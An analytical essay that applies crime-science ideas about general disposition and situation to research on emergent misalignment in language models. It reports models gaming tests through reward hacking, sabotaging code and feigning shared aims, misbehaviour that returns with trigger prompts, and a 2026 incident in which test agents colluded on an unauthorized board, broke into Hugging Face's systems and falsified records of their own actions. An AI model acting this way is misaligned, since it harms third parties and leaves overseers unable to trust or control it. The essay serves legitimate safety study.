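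Both the content and the format of the data mattered. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice and other datasets as small computer functions, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. This is hard to explain with a simple persona account, because a character who gives dangerous medical advice should be just as malicious when writing it as code. A defender of the account could reply that a snippet of code reveals less about its author's character.

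Li and colleagues also tested whether different datasets produce the same internal change. In a model called Olmo, they compared the average activations behind aligned and misaligned answers to find a direction associated with misalignment. The directions after medical and financial training were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the directions after medical and insecure-code training were not (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3 per cent.

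That last result is hard to reconcile with a single disposition in Olmo, but it doesn't directly contradict the OpenAI result, in which one feature became more active after training on both code and advice. The directions Li and colleagues extracted include everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, so differences between code and conversation may hide a smaller component that both share. The two teams also studied different models.

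Their comparison with deliberate role-play is weaker. They told four models to act evil and found an average correlation between distance and evil of only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the average of −0.08 combines correlations ranging from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the evil instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning (−0.65). An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, whereas a persona learned from examples might appear mainly in conversations that resemble them.

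A shared disposition and similarity to the data may both be at work. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. The rate on the training subject predicted the rate elsewhere through the equation

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads. For a given pair of subjects, different models and most training settings followed roughly the same line, as they would if one underlying quantity governed both rates.

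The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice, β, depended on which layers the researchers trained. It was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose 10 per cent of do-it-yourself answers are unsafe when half the medical answers are. If the medical rate then rises to 84 per cent, the do-it-yourself rate will rise to about 26 per cent with the steeper slope but only about 18 per cent with the flatter one. A model can therefore learn the narrow habit well while acquiring less of the general tendency, so the two are at least partly separate.

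Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to flatter users, and found that flattery spread easily whether they updated early or late layers. But they studied unsafe advice and flattery separately, tracking each across several topics. Giving unsafe advice about both medicine and power tools is like stealing from two different shops, so the results concern how far a behaviour spreads between settings, not how varied a model's misbehaviour becomes.

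### Losing the difference between characters

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's general ability to represent characters. They call this persona-model collapse. An undamaged model can answer as a cautious accountant or a reckless teenager and keep the two distinct. After collapse, its characters become cruder and less consistent, and its normal assistant character may degrade in the same way.

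The researchers tested four models, each in its original form and after training on secure or insecure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered each question ten times per character, which gave about 30,000 answers per version.

Insecure code made the answers more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19 to 73 per cent. The researchers' measure of how consistently a character repeats its answers fell by an average of 75 per cent across the four models. General ability, as measured by a knowledge test, did not fall detectably, and GPT-4o still succeeded every time it was told to look up a number in a table.

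Much of this damage came from fine-tuning in general. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48 per cent, accounting for more than half of the total increase, and reduced consistency across the four models by 60 per cent. Only the remaining differences could come from the security flaws. The effect was also much smaller when Costa and Vicente gave two models milder fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

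The researchers looked for collapse inside one model, Qwen3-235B, by having it play 1,000 characters and measuring how many independent directions distinguished the characters in its activations. In the final layer, this number was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. That fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the fall after training on secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. They trained each version once, so a repeat might give a different result.

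Their evidence against a simple change of character is more direct. When they told the original models to play a toxic character, the models rated care and fairness low. Most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code, without any role-play, rated nearly all moral values highly. The toxic characters they tried do not match what fine-tuning produced, although another character might.

Collapse could still explain why different misbehaviours appear together. A model that keeps less consistently to the assistant character might give dangerous advice, lie and insult people without having acquired a harmful aim. The nearest human parallel is low self-control, which explains many kinds of crime by a missing capacity rather than a motive. Costa and Vicente do not test this link between collapse and particular misbehaviours. They accept that a model may both shift towards a darker character and lose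 the distinctions between characters.

### Whether one control means one disposition

Steering is the main evidence that a persona causes many misbehaviours. But the fact that changing one feature changes many behaviours doesn't by itself show that they share one disposition, because a single intervention can affect things that are otherwise separate. Closing a street of bars might reduce fights, thefts and drug sales, even if different people with different motives committed them.

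The way researchers find these features also favours broad ones. Wang and colleagues kept the features with the greatest effect on a total misalignment score, so a feature that affected only one kind of answer was less likely to reach the final ten. Because the total measures the amount of misbehaviour rather than its variety, a large increase could still come mostly from one kind.

Wang and colleagues measured different kinds of misbehavior separately and found that the toxic persona affected only some of them. Strengthening it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while strengthening a feature connected with satire did increase factual errors. The mix of misbehavior also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful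 recommendations. None of these mixes matched the effect of any single feature.

Vetter and colleagues found the same pattern. Three features in Gemma 2 each caused misalignment in more than 30 per cent of answers, but one produced declarations of world domination, another rigid rules about gender and the third calls for mass mobilization. Weakening the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen also did not consistently remove misalignment from fine-tuned models. If a single feature had sustained the misbehaviour, weakening it should have worked whichever harmful data the model had learned from.

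Thomson's dice, none of which counted towards every test, fit these findings better than a master switch does. Harmful fine-tuning may likewise strengthen a group of overlapping features, each of which encourages some misbehaviours and not others. Together they would look like one persona on a test that combines all misbehaviours into a single score. The features in GPT-4o do overlap. The directions of the ten strongest are more similar to each other than random directions are, but they are not equivalent.

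A stricter test would fine-tune a model on insecure code while holding the toxic persona feature at its original level. If that persona is the disposition behind the misbehaviour, the model should learn to write insecure code but show none of the other kinds of misbehaviour. If some of those kinds still appear, they must have another cause.

### Which misbehaviours go together

Domingues and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on the mix of misbehaviour after fine-tuning. They trained eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned versions, and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery of the user and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how far the fine-tuned model had moved from its original rate r towards the worst possible rate:

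Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

A behaviour that rises from 20 to 60 per cent has a Δ of 0.5, because the 40-point rise is half of the 80 points possible.

The overall amount of misbehaviour varied widely between models. The average Δ was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.08 for the newer Gemma-4-31B and almost 0 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's result may reflect the training method, which left much of that model's unusual design unchanged. Ministral lost some general ability, which may explain part of its high score.

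Behaviours did tend to rise together. In the published averages for the eight models, Δ for false statements and Δ for dangerous advice correlate at about 0.95, while those for flattery and deception correlate at only about 0.45. These figures are rough because there are only eight models, and they have the same weakness as correlations between crimes. If some models learn more than others from any fine-tuning, all their misbehaviours will increase together, whether they come from one disposition or many habits.

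Comparing versions with the same overall rate removes much of this difference in amount. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned versions with identical rates of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in Δ for at least one behaviour. The median largest difference within a pair was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the researchers measured the same version twice on different samples of questions. Models can therefore misbehave equally often in quite different ways, as we would expect if they had separate habits or several overlapping features. Domingues and colleagues trained each version only once, so they do not know how much the mix of behaviours would vary if they repeated the same training.

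Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models that companies had already released, using 904 realistic scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. Here too, a model that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, with an average correlation of 0.54. A single factor accounted for 60 per cent of the variance, and scores on every behaviour except self-preservation increased with it.

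Some criminologists infer a single trait from this same pattern, and the same rival explanation applies here. A company that trains thoroughly against deception probably also trains against privacy violations and dangerous advice. If the thoroughness of training explained 54 per cent of the variance in each behaviour, and nothing else connected the behaviours, their average correlation would be 0.54. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across many objectives could have produced their factor. More capable models also scored better on the factor (a correlation of 0.72), so it may partly reflect general ability.

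Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model against a single misbehaviour, such as deception, and measuring the other 36. If the others improved by similar amounts, a general disposition would be the better explanation. If only deception improved, the correlation among misbehaviours across released models would be due more to companies training against many misbehaviours at once.

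## Language models: instructions, tasks and other agents as situations

Researchers routinely put the same language model in two situations at once and compare what happens, which is impossible with a person. They can start a thousand copies of one model, give half of them one task and half another, and count how often each group misbehaves. The copies have identical weights, so none has a more dishonest or reckless disposition than the rest. Any difference in their behaviour must come from the context (the instructions, task and messages each copy receives) or from random sampling, because models usually choose each word partly by chance.

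Running many copies of a model in each context shows how much of the difference between contexts could be due to chance. If 10 per cent of 500 copies cheat on one task and 20 per cent of another 500 cheat on a second, the difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, which is far too large to be chance.

Kinds of misbehaviour can also correlate across identical copies of a model when the copies work in different contexts, just as kinds of offending can correlate across people with equal propensity but unequal exposure. Suppose half the copies receive solvable tasks, on which they cheat in 2 per cent of runs and lie in 1 per cent. The other half receive impossible tasks, on which they cheat in 20 per cent of runs and lie in 10 per cent. If a researcher tests each copy in 100 runs for cheating and 100 separate runs for lying, the two rates will correlate at about 0.85 across the copies.

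However, this experiment cannot show how much disposition matters, because the copies it compares do not differ in disposition. Whichever model the researcher picks, context will explain any variation that chance does not. Another model might cheat in 0.1 per cent of runs on solvable tasks and 1 per cent on impossible ones. Both models would then cheat ten times as often on impossible tasks, but the first would still cheat twenty times as often as the second. The first model's copies may share a disposition that causes this higher rate, but comparing them with each other would not reveal it. Researchers therefore also need to compare differently trained copies in the same contexts.

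### How cheating spread to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead alter the test so that the program passes. They taught a model about such tricks through instructions or specially written documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, and it learned to cheat on them.

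The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a programming assistant, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for their own paper. The result therefore concerns the range of the model's misbehaviour as well as the amount.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it takes a series of actions such as editing files and running programs. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) cite this as evidence that later fine-tuning may not repair behaviour outside chat.

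The likely reason is that safety training rewards good behaviour only in the situations it covers. A conversation with a worried user has little in common with a long session of editing files, so training on one can leave behaviour in the other almost unchanged. More varied safety training did work, which supports this explanation. The same explanation may account for why a little correct health advice was enough to repair a model that OpenAI had trained on insecure code, since the advice and the main test questions had the same question-and-answer form.

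The model could still have a single disposition even though it behaves differently in chat and in agentic tasks. A teenager who steals may behave well in front of teachers because he has learned what they punish. Training on chat may likewise have taught the model restraint in chat without changing its general tendency.

### When the instructions allow the cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried training the model with instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment did not appear.

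This result is hard to explain by habit alone. The model learned to hack and earned rewards for it with or without the new instructions. If practising one bad act were enough to strengthen others, the misalignment should have spread in both cases. A fixed trait does not explain it either. If hacking only revealed a malicious character the model had from the start, changing the training instructions should not have prevented that character from appearing later.

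One explanation is that the model learned from what the hacking implied about its character. Hacking against instructions fits a character that breaks rules, while hacking that the instructions allow does not. Situational Action Theory makes a similar distinction for people, since it defines crime by the rule broken rather than by the physical act.

The technique also works with other training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models kept the narrow habit but showed far less misalignment in other areas.

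A separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), contains a simple mathematical model that could explain this. Training under an instruction changes how often the model misbehaves under that instruction, and a fraction k of the change carries over to ordinary use:

Change in ordinary use = k × (rate after training − rate before training)

Both rates on the right apply when the instruction is present. If k is 1, the whole change carries over. The following invented figures show how one instruction could separate a narrow habit from general malice:

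| | Insecure code | Malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with the "evil" instruction | 10% | 85% |
| After training, with the same instruction | 90% | 90% |
| Change with the instruction | 80 points | 5 points |
| Change in ordinary use, if k is 0.5 | 40 points | 2.5 points |

The instruction already makes the original model malicious, so training adds little malice. But the instruction does not make the model write the particular flaws in the examples, so training has to teach those. The paper's experiments fit this explanation, because instructions that provoked more of the unwanted behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. On this account, the instruction only has to produce the behaviour before training starts, and the model need not understand the instruction as permission.

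### Misbehaviour that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation may hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes tests on models whose fine-tuning had led them to identify as Hitler. One group was trained with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might. Without any instruction, none of these models identified as Hitler, but with the original instruction they did so 90 per cent of the time. Close paraphrases of the instruction also brought the behaviour back.

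Their other answers followed a similar pattern. Without an instruction, 2 per cent were misaligned, compared with 11 per cent for models trained without the inoculation. With some test prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13 per cent. In models trained with a different inoculation instruction, even a request to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant significantly increased misalignment.

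*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine a model's bad behaviour to prompts containing an invented word. The researchers taught the model that the word referred to a "quarantine" context and included it in the prompt while fine-tuning on risky advice. But related cues, such as telling the model that it was in quarantine mode, also increased misalignment. These cues had no such effect without the fine-tuning.

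The model often still gave misaligned answers when a prompt negated the original instruction, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A model that understood the instruction as permission should behave differently when a prompt withdraws that permission. This model seems to have responded more to the instruction's words than to their meaning, as the cue-based explanation predicts. The experiment used a different method from MacDiarmid's, so it does not show that their model responded the same way.

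### How consistent the character is

If harmful fine-tuning gives a model a persona, that persona should appear both when the model gives advice and when it describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each copy 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and used an AI judge to rate how harmful the answers were.

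The researchers then compared this behaviour with several kinds of self-report. In one test, each copy read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose the one it resembled more. In another, it read its own answer beside an invented alternative and chose the one it was more likely to give. The copies also rated themselves directly. The researchers repeated some of the tests with Llama 3.1 70B.

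| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
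| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

Harmful training did not produce the same character every time. All the copies behaved harmfully, but those in the top three rows also described themselves as misaligned, while the other three described themselves as aligned. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent and the second inverted.

The percentages for harmful answers make the copies look more consistently harmful than they were, because a question counted if even one of its ten answers was harmful. If every question had the same chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, a 10 per cent chance would produce the 65 per cent for insecure code. The rate for a single attempt was lower in every copy. The percentages also measure the amount of harmful behaviour, not its variety, because they combine all the topics in one score.

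The two choice tests overlap more than they seem to. The second test paired each copy's own answer with an invented one of the opposite kind, so one option was always harmful and the other harmless. A copy that always picked the harmful option would therefore appear to recognize its harmful answers and disown its harmless ones. The coherent copies did roughly that, while the inverted ones preferred the harmless option. The test may therefore measure which kind of answer a copy identifies with rather than how well it recognizes its own work.

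The inverted copies could each have a single, dishonest persona, since a deceptive character might also behave harmfully and claim to be aligned. Their direct self-ratings are some evidence against this. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original model rated itself 0.04. A consistent deceiver would have had reason to stay near the original model's score.

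Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that training can change behaviour without changing self-description to the same extent. In each copy, the directions associated with harmful behaviour and with self-assessment were almost unrelated. Additional training on claims of being conscious, before copies learned to give harmful advice, made them later rate themselves as more misaligned but hardly changed their behaviour.

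The term "coherent persona" may still imply more than the results show. A model playing a malicious character would call itself malicious without examining its own workings, just as an actor playing a thief would call himself a thief. It is also unclear why the datasets produced different results. The three that led to coherent copies all came from one earlier paper and the other three came from two others, so the difference might lie in how each team wrote its examples rather than in what the examples were about.

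### Hundreds of agents in one incident

A model's situation can also include other agents, which are running copies of a model that use tools to work through a task. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

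The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It had to rely heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and it warns that these systems made mistakes.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly. Among agents that used the board, the main set of records covers 1,074 running the internal model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures imply that about 60 per cent of the internal model's agents joined the attack, compared with about 30 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR does not make this comparison, and the two groups may have had different tasks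 or been active at different times.

A difference between the models cannot explain why most of the non-participants did not take part. Even if none of the 122 GPT-5.6 Sol agents had participated, they would account for only about a quarter of the 500 or so non-participants. The rest ran the same internal model as most of the attackers, so circumstances or chance must explain why they did not join.

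Many of the agents that did not take part were probably not running during the attack, so they were not necessarily unwilling. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore understates how readily the agents joined when they had the chance. But we cannot tell from nearly universal participation whether the cause was a strong situation, a shared disposition or both.

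### Impossible tasks and messages from peers

The agents that found the board had usually received an impossible task, so they were not a random sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

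The agents most involved also used very large amounts of reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some had budgets far larger than those of OpenAI's public products. An agent that could neither solve its task nor stop therefore had much more time to look for ways around the rules.

The agents' messages to one another provided encouragement as well as opportunities. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorized code until a fellow agent told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline. But at least one agent in the same surroundings called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

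The effect of peers is hard to separate from the effect of opportunity. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems and others learned of it. The other agents then had both an example and the means to follow it. An accomplice can likewise provide both encouragement and practical help, such as a car.

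The agents' written reasoning suggests that the task mattered more than loyalty. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The system found that 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program that scored their work, 25 had an assignment or a share of the work from other agents, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not check these labels carefully, and an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

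### What the agents brought with them

Some of this behaviour began before the July test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around its internet restrictions. The first message asking other agents for help came four days later. An agent therefore did not need other agents to start breaking rules, although their involvement later made much larger projects possible.

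Training may also have strengthened the tendency. The agents of the internal model had trained while an earlier message board existed. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the systems around a task both increased during a training run that contributed to this model. It believes the communication began when agents extended what they had learned from authorized teamwork. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

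Comparing different models in similar tests gives some further evidence that the task is important. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five advanced models it examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, at rates between 8 and 14 per cent. The rates might be similar because the models faced similar situations, or because companies train their models in similar ways.

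The agents' misbehaviour was varied as well as frequent. Besides breaking into computer systems, some gave misleading descriptions of what they were doing, and about 7 per cent of the agents METR examined falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Most of these acts served one aim, passing an impossible test, so a general taste for wrongdoing is not needed to explain their variety. A burglar who steals a car to reach a house and later lies to the police also commits several offences for one purpose. METR counted how many agents did each thing but did not measure how varied each agent's misbehaviour was.

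A controlled repeat could separate these influences. Researchers could give copies of the internal model the same impossible tasks and budgets, then divide them into three groups. The first would see no messages, the second would see the technical information from the board with no sign that other agents were using it, and the third would see the full messages. Running the same comparison on copies from before and after the training run in which unauthorized communication increased would show how much the training contributed. But METR could not run new tests on the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.
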